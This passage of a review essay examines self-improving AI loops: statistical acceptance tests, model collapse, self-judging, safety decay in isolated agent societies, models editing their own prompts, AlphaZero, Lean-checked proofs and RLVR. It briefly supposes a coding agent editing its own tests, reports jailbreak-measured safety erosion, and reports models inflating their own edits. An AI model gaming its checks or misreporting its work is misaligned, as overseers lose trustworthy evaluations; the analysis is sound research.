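The VC dimension of a family of models, a measure of its capacity, is the size of the largest set of points that the models can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues consider the family of all models that the agent's rules could ever lead it to. They prove that learning has a distribution-free guarantee if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Such a guarantee means that a number of examples set by the desired accuracy and confidence is enough, whatever process generates the data. Limiting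 the capacity of each version separately does not provide this guarantee. A family with one model has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move through enough such families can label any set of points in any way.

The acceptance rule has two parts. First, the new version must belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with capacity at most $K$. Second, its error on validation data must be lower than the old version's by at least $2\varepsilon + \tau$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between measured and true error likely for any model in the family, and $\tau$ is the true improvement required. The new version's true error is at most $\varepsilon$ above its measured error, and the old version's is at most $\varepsilon$ below. Subtracting both gaps from the measured gain leaves a true improvement of at least $\tau$.

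The size of $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{(K + \ln(1/\delta_V))/n_v}$, where $n_v$ is the number of validation examples and $\delta_V$ is the allowed chance of failure. If the unspecified constant in this bound is 1, a family with $K = 10$, 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.036$. To guarantee a real gain of one percentage point, a candidate must beat the current version by 8.2 points on the validation set. If the error starts at 30% and the best model in the family reaches 10%, the rule can accept at most 20 changes. Like Scrivens's ceiling, this limits the number of steps, but the system could still reach the best model in the family.

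With a capacity of one million, the same calculation gives $\varepsilon = 10$. No error rate can fall by more than 1, so the rule would never accept anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more than a million parameters and often do well on new data. They reply that a self-modifying learner differs from a fixed large network because it can keep enlarging the family it chooses from. But their proof that an agent will exceed every limit assumes a utility function that rewards extra capacity for its own sake.

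Any family of models that fits in a real computer's memory also meets the theorem's condition of finite capacity, because $b$ bits can store at most $2^b$ different models, and a family of that size has a VC dimension of at most $b$. For 7.6 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, though, $b$ is about 120 billion, and a guarantee based on that figure would need a comparable number of examples. The danger is real for an agent that learns from little data, but we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular large network will generalise.

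A candidate's score on a held-out test of 10,000 new examples is usually within about one percentage point of its true accuracy, whatever the candidate's capacity. The acceptance rule includes the factor $K$ because the same validation data must be used to test every model that the agent might propose. Wang and colleagues allow this reuse only if the designers fix the family and the thresholds before they see the data. Designers who can get new data for each candidate can leave out $K$.

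### Certificates in place of proofs

Statistical Gödel Machines replace the Gödel machine's proof that a change is useful with statistical evidence from fresh data. Wu and colleagues freeze a candidate, compare it with the current version on newly drawn examples, and adopt it only if the evidence is strong enough. The candidate can't alter the evaluator, the examples or the record of how much risk the run has used.

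One form of acceptance test works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and wagers a fraction $\lambda$ of the current stake on each comparison. Each comparison multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda X$, where $X$ is the candidate's score minus the current version's and lies between $-1$ and 1. The test accepts the candidate once the stake reaches $1/\alpha$. If the candidate is no better on average, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

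To control errors over the whole run, Wu and colleagues lower $\alpha$ with each attempt, for example to $0.05/[k(k+1)]$ at attempt $k$. These levels add up to 0.05, so the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%. For a change to be adopted, the stake must reach 40 at the first attempt, 120 at the second and 2,200 at the tenth.

Small improvements become hard to accept under this schedule. In one simulation, candidates had an average gain of 0.10, and the test could use up to 512 comparisons per candidate, each scored $+1$ or $-1$. It accepted 28.7% of these improvements at a significance level of 0.05, but only 4.6% at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. No test with that much data could have accepted more than 14.6% at the stricter level.

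Wu and colleagues also prove a limit that resembles Scrivens's. If the evidence from any one attempt can favour an improvement only up to a fixed strength, the expected number of acceptances is finite. For instance, if no result is more than 10,000 times as likely under a real improvement as under no improvement, a total risk of 0.05 allows at most 500 expected acceptances of real improvements. Collecting more evidence at later attempts avoids the limit but requires increasing resources.

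Their controlled experiment adjusted a program that calculates integrals, with success measured on 36 functions. Each of the 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposals. A simple rule that adopted any candidate ahead after eight comparisons made at least one bad change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical test made no bad changes and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. The shrinking levels weren't needed for this result, since a test that used 0.05 at every attempt also made no errors and reached the same success rate with slightly fewer comparisons. In a separate simulation, the shrinking levels did reduce errors, but nearly all the changes they kept out had no effect, and the system ended with lower performance.

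The method has had only a short trial on a real learning system. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 categories and let the loop propose new learning rates. The first proposal raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 comparisons, and the test accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on development data but lost 0.02 in the new comparison, so the test rejected it. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. Wu and colleagues no longer count gains from their earlier image-classification and spacecraft-landing experiments as certified, because the recorded evidence doesn't support the decisions to accept those changes.

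### Allowing a share of mistakes

A limit on the chance of even one error becomes harder to meet as a run gets longer. Gao, Qi and Cui's method TRUST, from *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), instead limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that should have been rejected. If the limit is 5%, a run with 1,000 accepted changes may contain about 50 bad ones. Scrivens's first condition, by contrast, requires the total to stay finite however many good changes accumulate.

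TRUST uses the same kind of bet as Wu and colleagues but can become more lenient as it accepts more changes. Suppose a limit of 10% is divided evenly over 20 rounds. The first round then has an error level of 0.005, so the stake must reach 200. After nine acceptances, the level is ten times as high and a stake of 20 is enough. A language model can give more of the limit to candidates that look promising. It reads the proposed change and the feedback from earlier rounds but decides before the new validation results arrive, so its judgement can't weaken the guarantee.

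Gao and colleagues also count accepting a change as an error only if the change lowers the true score by at least $\varepsilon$. This makes useful changes easier to accept, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far smaller losses can add up. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 accepted losses of 0.9 points would lower the score by 18 points, and none would count as an error. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on updates to medical prediction models, which studied this gradual decline as "bio-creep".

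The method draws its validation tasks from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, so later candidates may do well because the loop has adapted to those particular tasks. Gao and colleagues correct for this by requiring a higher score when the next task is likely to be a repeat. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a correction strength $\beta$ of 0.01, a fresh task counts in the candidate's favour if the candidate scores no more than 0.02 below the current version. If the task is certain to be a repeat, the candidate must score higher than the current version.

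The guarantee assumes that reuse never inflates an unacceptable candidate's average result by more than this correction allows. The designers choose $\beta$, and the procedure doesn't ensure that they choose it well. The 10% limit may not hold if $\beta$ is too small, and the test rejects useful changes if it is too large. The risk also grows during a run, because the loop can adapt further to the pool with each round of feedback.

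The experiments let agents rewrite their own scaffolds, using two language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash) on each of three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents), DROP (reading questions that often involve arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems). A greedy rule accepted every candidate with a higher validation score, and on average 45.59% of the changes it accepted were inferior. TRUST reduced this to 2.78%, even though any loss, however small, counted as inferior. TRUST's average final gain was 24.84 percentage points, more than that of any other statistical method tested. The largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.047 points under TRUST and 4.963 under the greedy rule, so most of the greedy rule's mistakes must have been small.

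When mistakes only lower performance, wrongly accepting a few changes in every hundred may be reasonable if it speeds up progress, since later improvements can make up for the losses. The same error rate would be dangerous for a constraint. If even one accepted change lets the coding agent edit its tests, every later score becomes unreliable.

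## What happens when nothing outside the loop decides

Every acceptance test so far has relied on something the agent can't rewrite, such as fresh data or a safety check. Some loops have no such outside check, as when a model trains on text it wrote, or picks the best of its own answers and learns from those. If these loops improved as much as loops with an outside judge, the judge would be unnecessary.

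### Model collapse

The simplest such loop involves no judgement. It starts with a collection of 100 different sentences. In each round, a program draws 100 sentences at random from the collection, with repeats allowed, and the draws become the next collection. A given sentence has a $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ chance of not being drawn in the first round, so about 63 of the originals survive. A lost sentence can't return, because the program draws only from the current collection. About 16 originals are left after ten rounds, and it takes roughly 200 rounds, on average, until every sentence is a copy of the same one.

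The program reliably loses variety, but its average quality need not fall. If 90 of the original sentences are true, the expected share of true sentences stays at 90% in every round, although each run ends with all of them true or none. Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) reported a similar loss of variety in trained models. In Chen and colleagues' summary, models trained repeatedly on their own outputs lose the rare parts of the original distribution and then degenerate. Unlike the program, a real model also writes new sentences, some of them wrong, so its average quality can fall too.

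The program loses sentences because it throws the old collection away each round. If it kept the old collection and added each round's 100 draws to it, no original sentence could vanish, and the random drift would slow because each new batch would be a smaller part of the whole. A sentence that started with a 1% share would typically end up within one percentage point of that share, however long the program ran.

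Researchers have since disagreed about how serious the problem is. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Zenil that a loop degenerates if the share of outside information in it shrinks towards zero. But in the example that discards nothing, variety survives even though the original sentences' share of the collection shrinks towards zero, so the argument can't hold for every way of mixing old and new data. Other researchers treat collapse as an engineering problem. For models that train on their own reasoning, one study in the survey traces collapse to unbalanced data and excessively long reasoning, and finds both fixable.

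### Judging one's own answers

Training on answers that a judge has approved can improve a model in a way that resampling alone can't, even if the judge is the model itself. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers to maths problems right. It writes 100 answers, rereads them, and approves 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so training on them could raise its score from 40% to 50%. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, only 40% of the answers it kept would be right, and its approvals would give it nothing to learn from.

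Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. In slightly shortened notation, it is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f),$$

where $J(f)$ is the average score of the generating model $f$, and $f_g$ is what remains of its answers after the judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Under the definition, a model can improve from its own judgement if it approves right answers more often than wrong ones. This is a weaker requirement than the common summary, which says the model must judge better than it produces. For example, a model that answers correctly 90% of the time might approve only 70% of its right answers and reject only 70% of its wrong ones. It judges less accurately than it answers, but of every 100 answers it keeps 63 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so about 95% of the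 answers it keeps are right.

Many models gain little or nothing from judging their own answers. Song and colleagues took 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing under nearly every method of judging. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly, and judging its answers added less than one percentage point, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Small sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved only 2% of them and gained nothing from judging its answers. The 72-billion-parameter version improved from 9% to 26% when its own judgement was used to filter its answers.

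The gains also ran out quickly. When Qwen-1.5 models trained repeatedly on the maths answers they approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and this took no longer in larger models. The example above suggests that this happens because the judge repeats its mistakes. If it made new random errors in every round, at the same rates, the score would climb from 40% to 50%, 60% and 69%, and pass 97% after ten rounds. If it instead approves the same 36 wrong answers every time, the second round rejects nothing and the score stays at 50%.

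The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. Over the rounds, it rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. They suggest that the models failed to recognise correct answers they rarely produced, so training made those answers even rarer. Some of the first round's gain came from two of the models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

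The gap widened with a stronger judge and narrowed with a stronger generator, because the generator's remaining mistakes were harder to spot. When one model did both jobs, its gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew with pre-training compute. Current models are far larger than the ones tested, so they may gain more per round, but these experiments give no reason to expect them to keep improving for more rounds.

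### Noise and systematic error

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, asks when noise overwhelms what a loop learns. If the judge gives every output the same score, the updates cancel out on average and expected ability doesn't change, much like the share of true sentences in the resampling program. If the scores differ, Chojecki writes each update as

$$\hat{g} = \rho\, g^* + \xi_G + \xi_V + b.$$

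Here $g^*$ is the direction that would raise the true score fastest, and $\rho$ measures how well the loop's own scores agree with the true ones. The random errors $\xi_G$ and $\xi_V$ come from generating answers and from judging them, and $b$ is a systematic error. Let $\eta$ be the size of the update step and $L$ a bound on how sharply the true score curves. The expected score rises if

$$\rho > \frac{\eta L}{2}\left(\rho^2 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_G} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{SNR}_V}\right),$$

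where each $\mathrm{SNR}$ compares the strength of the useful signal with one kind of noise. With $\rho = 1$, $\eta L = 0.1$ and both ratios at 0.1, the right side is $0.05 \times (1 + 10 + 10) = 1.05$, and the condition fails. An exact checker removes the judging noise, which lowers the right side to 0.55.

Chojecki calls the failing case the "Hallucination Barrier". A model that only asks itself whether an answer is correct judges about as noisily as it generates, so its progress usually stops. But the inequality is only a sufficient condition, so a loop that fails it may still improve. Halving the step size would also lower the right side to about 0.53, so this kind of noise slows a loop without stopping it.

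Systematic error is harder to escape, because a judge that approves the same wrong answers in every round will do so at any step size. The theorem assumes that $b$ is negligible, which is least plausible when a model judges itself. Chen and colleagues cite research by Tan and colleagues on how rewards tied to a model's own confidence reinforce its most confident mistakes.

### Whether safety must decay in isolation

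The loops above pursue an objective. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, make a claim about constraints. They argue that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction and unchanging safety. The proof begins as follows:

1. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal distribution of outputs under human safety standards, $\Theta_t$ the parameters of all the agents after round $t$, and $D_t$ the data they generate in that round.
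2. Isolation means that the next state depends on $\pi^*$ only through the present state. The history therefore forms a Markov chain, $\pi^* \to \Theta_0 \to D_1 \to \Theta_1 \to \dots$
3. The data-processing inequality states that processing can't add information about a source. Hence $I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$, where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another.

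The inequality prevents information about safety from rising but allows it to stay constant, so it does not show that this information inevitably degrades, as Wang and colleagues conclude. Suppose the standard consists of 20 yes-or-no rulings about permitted actions, each equally likely to go either way as far as an outsider knows. A file that lists them holds 20 bits of information. If the file is part of the system and no update changes it, the system still holds 20 bits after every round. The system also remains isolated, because people wrote the file before the first round.

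The decay comes from further assumptions. In the model, every agent retrains in every round, using only newly generated data. If a certain kind of refusal makes up 1 in 1,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance of containing none, as in the resampling program. Wang and colleagues then assume that a behaviour becomes less likely, on average, when neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. Safety can erode under these assumptions, but they claim in their corollary only that this is the typical outcome.

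One of their proposed remedies is to compare the agents regularly with the original base model and partly reset them if they have drifted too far. The base model serves as a frozen copy of the standard, so the comparison needs no new outside information. The impossibility result therefore applies to systems in which every part keeps changing. A frozen copy still has to be enforced, because it has no effect if no process consults it. It also can't settle every case, since 20 rulings don't decide a case they don't cover.

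The evidence from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, consists of selected conversations, such as one in which agents elaborate an invented religion called Crustafarianism. Wang and colleagues don't measure how common such exchanges are. Their measurements come from two small systems, both built on Qwen3-8B and run for 20 rounds. In one, a questioner wrote problems and a solver trained on them. In the other, agents talked to each other and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with an automated jailbreak method, using 50 harmful requests, and asked them 817 questions that test truthfulness.

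In the system that trained its weights, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the system with memory, vulnerability to jailbreaks rose more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. The attacks already drew fairly harmful answers at the start, as the score of 3.6 shows. The experiment compared the two closed loops with each other but included no loop that received outside correction. Qi and colleagues, who developed the harmfulness scale, had already found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety even when nobody intends it to. Isolation may have contributed to the decline, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of repeated training.

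### Ability without new information

A closed loop can become more capable without violating the data-processing inequality. The number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a program given the number already has all the information about them. It still has to compute them, and a program that learns to do so quickly has become more capable. Mutual information measures what unlimited computation could extract, so it doesn't measure the benefit of carrying out the computation. Programs that master Go by playing against themselves improve in this way, with the rules as the only outside check.

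This may explain the difference between the trivia and sudoku results. The solution to a sudoku follows from the digits on the page, so a model that is good enough at checking can improve by trying and rejecting answers. It can't do this with a fact it doesn't know if nothing it has implies that fact. Chen and colleagues cite a position paper in which Schaul argues that a closed system can master any capability if it has informative feedback that matches the goal, broad enough experience and enough capacity. Without an outside judge, the feedback condition is the difficult one to meet.

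A safety standard is like trivia in that a system that has lost the record of which actions people decided to forbid can't recover it through any amount of computation. A closed loop can therefore gain capability while its information about what is forbidden stays the same or shrinks. That makes the worry behind the trilemma reasonable, even though the proof doesn't establish it.

### Models that edit their own instructions

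Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six commercial language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Their weights stayed the same. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it in test conversations. It then adopted the draft, wrote another or declared itself finished. Stroganov ran each model nine times: three with the goal of creating a better version of itself, three with the goal of creating a happier one, and three with no goal.

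Stroganov later audited edits from the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. For each comparison, the model answered a question it had used in its own tests, once under the old prompt and once under the new. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose between the two answers without knowing which was which. A choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

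| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (all goals) | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Gemini-3 Pro, the sixth model, stopped in 2 of 9 runs but was no longer available for the audit. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue through 101 versions, and it never stopped. GPT-4o called one edit a "remarkable evolution", although the edit mostly swapped adjectives and section titles. Opus did best, but most of its wins came from its first prompt. Opus and Sonnet together made only six later edits, which were as likely to hurt as to help.

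The lack of an outside judge doesn't fully explain these failures, because the audit used the same models as judges. When the comparison was blind, GPT-5.1 rejected prompts it had previously adopted, by 8 to 3. For Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o together, the new prompt won only 7 of 58 comparisons. In the 631 notes assessing or justifying their edits, the models never considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. A fixed procedure that the models couldn't skip would probably have stopped many of these edits, even with the same models judging.

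The models' stated values changed less than their wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, and GPT-4o kept its version of them through all 101 prompts. But 22 of the 54 runs included words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty and then dropped them at some point. Stroganov measured only what the prompts contained, so the stability of these words doesn't show that any limit on the models' behaviour held.

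### How improvement follows the strength of the signal

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the more reliable the signal used to judge a loop, the more improvement its developers have been able to demonstrate. They rank proof checkers and program tests above learned judges, such as reward models and language models that grade answers. Learned judges are limited by their own competence, and a system under training can learn to exploit them. The lowest-ranked signals are a model's confidence in its answers and the agreement among those answers.

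Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". It may partly reflect researchers' focus on mathematics and programming, where strong checkers are common, experiments are quick to run and gains are easy to prove. Weak signals can sometimes help too. The survey describes a method that improved a model's programming by training it on its own samples, with no verifier and no teacher. The sampling leaves out unlikely words, so it selects partly by the model's own confidence.

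The survey's most direct evidence is the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. A single verification step in the third round got the answers changing again. New content isn't necessarily better, but the result suggests that a loop may need only occasional outside checks, though nobody has yet established how much checking is enough.

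## Training against exact checkers: games, formal proofs and reasoning

A model that judges its own answers stops improving when it keeps approving the same mistakes. In board games, formal proofs and many maths problems, a fixed procedure can judge every answer correctly. The clearest examples of large gains under fixed criteria come from systems trained against such procedures.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without any human games to copy. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability $p$ for each legal move and a prediction $v$ of the final result, from $-1$ for a loss to 1 for a win. The weights start out random, and training repeats three steps:

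1. Before each move, the program searches about 800 continuations, using $p$ to choose which moves to explore and $v$ to evaluate where they lead. The share of the search spent on each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$.
2. The program plays both sides of the game and chooses moves according to $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1, 0 or $-1$.
3. An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce $(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p$, plus a small penalty on large weights.

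The first term brings the network's predictions closer to real results. The second brings its initial guess closer to what the search found by looking ahead, so the next search starts from a better one. Searching made AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program of the same kind, much stronger. DeepMind rated it at 3,055 Elo points when it played from the network alone and at 5,185 when it searched. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

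In each game, the same rules decided AlphaZero's first random games in training and its later matches against other programs. After nine hours of chess training on thousands of specialised chips, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of 57% and a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won 91% of its shogi games against the program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

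Results under the same rules remained informative because the opponent improved as fast as the player. If a random player trained only against Stockfish, it would lose every game, and the results would never show which of its moves were better. When it plays itself, it always faces an equally strong opponent, so either side can win, and the games that don't end in a draw help show which moves work better.

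AlphaGo Zero replaced its current network only if the new one won more than 55% of 400 games between them. An equally strong network would pass this test about 2% of the time. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated a single network continually, so it reached its playing strength without any step that could reject a bad update.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people write theorems and their proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and from theorems it has already accepted.

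DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) used Lean in a loop much like AlphaZero's. A language model proposed proof steps, a search combined them, and each proof that Lean accepted became training data. Another model supplied the problems by translating millions of them from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on those, so it could learn before it was able to solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

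A year later, an experimental OpenAI model did well on the exam without a formal checker such as Lean or any other tool, scoring 35 points within the human time limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language and that three former Olympiad winners graded them.

Lean can certify that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that this statement is the one people had in mind. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem copied carelessly from a textbook can end up meaning something different and perhaps much easier to prove. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof.

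### Checked and unchecked results in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years and that OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten. None of the proofs contains a "sorry", the placeholder that lets Lean skip an unproved step. Smaller companies use Lean too. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), Axiom's founding mathematician said that its system had in some cases gone from an open research problem to a machine-verified proof in about 24 hours.

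Much of the work that followed has only partial formal support. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. Lean would have rejected that argument. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be correct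 or fixable but some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. In September, OpenAI announced a solution by its model, with a Lean proof. A Cambridge-led team later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper published with it (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the uncertainty is about the written argument. A Lean proof also can't show who had the ideas. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

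| Result | What Lean has checked | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (August) | All ten | Formal proofs complete |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | A formal proof | The written paper doesn't match it |
| 372 families of results (October) | About 42% of the main results | Three manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics (October) | No public formal proof | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists reviews it |

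Results without a formal proof deserve more caution, even when the developer is confident. In the First Proof challenge, a set of ten research-level problems, OpenAI judged at least five of its attempts likely to be correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. But formal proofs can be much longer than informal ones. An OpenAI model took 18 pages to disprove a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because nobody had formalised a deep theorem that the proof relies on.

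The October manuscripts also cover only some of the roughly 4,000 problems the model attempted, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family of manuscripts answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions, because they are so specific. If so, the model may be starting to supply the problems that a loop based on a proof checker needs to keep going.

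In these releases, Lean checked finished proofs, whereas AlphaProof used Lean's checks as a training signal. The results therefore show how capable the models have become, but not how much training against an exact checker contributed.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

RLVR applies AlphaProof's idea to language models that reason in ordinary prose. The checker usually looks only at the final answer, or runs the final program against a set of tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out GRPO, a widely used version that works as follows:

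1. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. The checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group, by calculating the advantage $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about $-0.58$.
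4. An optimizer changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any one update.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. Similarly, a chess player that moves at random would learn nothing from losing every game to Stockfish.

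The full objective often includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference copy of the model. Without the clipping rule, it is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers, $\pi_\theta$, has moved from the reference distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single problem, the best possible distribution makes every correct attempt $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely relative to the wrong ones. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, the ideal trained model succeeds with probability

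$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is about 148 and $p^*$ is about 60%. With $p = 0$, $p^*$ is also 0 for any $\beta$. This calculation treats each problem separately. But in a real network, learning to solve one problem also changes the answers to others, which is how a problem with no successes can become solvable. The penalty penalizes any movement away from the reference model and doesn't protect any particular behaviour, so it is not a safety constraint.

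RLVR can greatly increase scores. In 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with rule-based rewards and no worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024, a US competition exam for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

A higher score on the first attempt may mean that the model can solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

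$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $k = 256$, this is $1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 92\%$. On 100 such problems, the model would solve about 1 on the first attempt and about 92 within 256 attempts. Training that raised $p$ to 60% would let it solve about 60 on the first attempt. That would be a large practical improvement, even if the model could still solve only problems that it had some chance of solving before.

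Yue and colleagues started the current dispute in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts $k$ grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

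Part of the base models' advantage at large $k$ may come from lucky guesses, however. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would produce the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite studies that use measures sensitive to the reasoning as well as the answer and take a more favourable view of RLVR.

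### Gains hidden by losses

Pass@k can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems, if its losses on other problems outweigh those gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training makes such losses likely. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already favours.

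They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems, without a KL penalty. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average first-attempt score on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. On three benchmarks with 976 problems in total, the base model failed to solve 265 problems in 256 attempts at each. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of those at least once, but after 20 passes it solved only 38. By then, it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

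The counts of gained and lost problems clearly show that the model lost some abilities, but they can't show how many it gained. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had just one correct answer in 256 attempts. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 77% chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts, so a second set of attempts by the untrained model would also have solved some of the 265. If the changes were due only to chance, there would be about as many gains as losses. After 20 passes of training, though, only 3 of the gained problems had five or more correct answers, while 32 of the lost ones had five or more before training.

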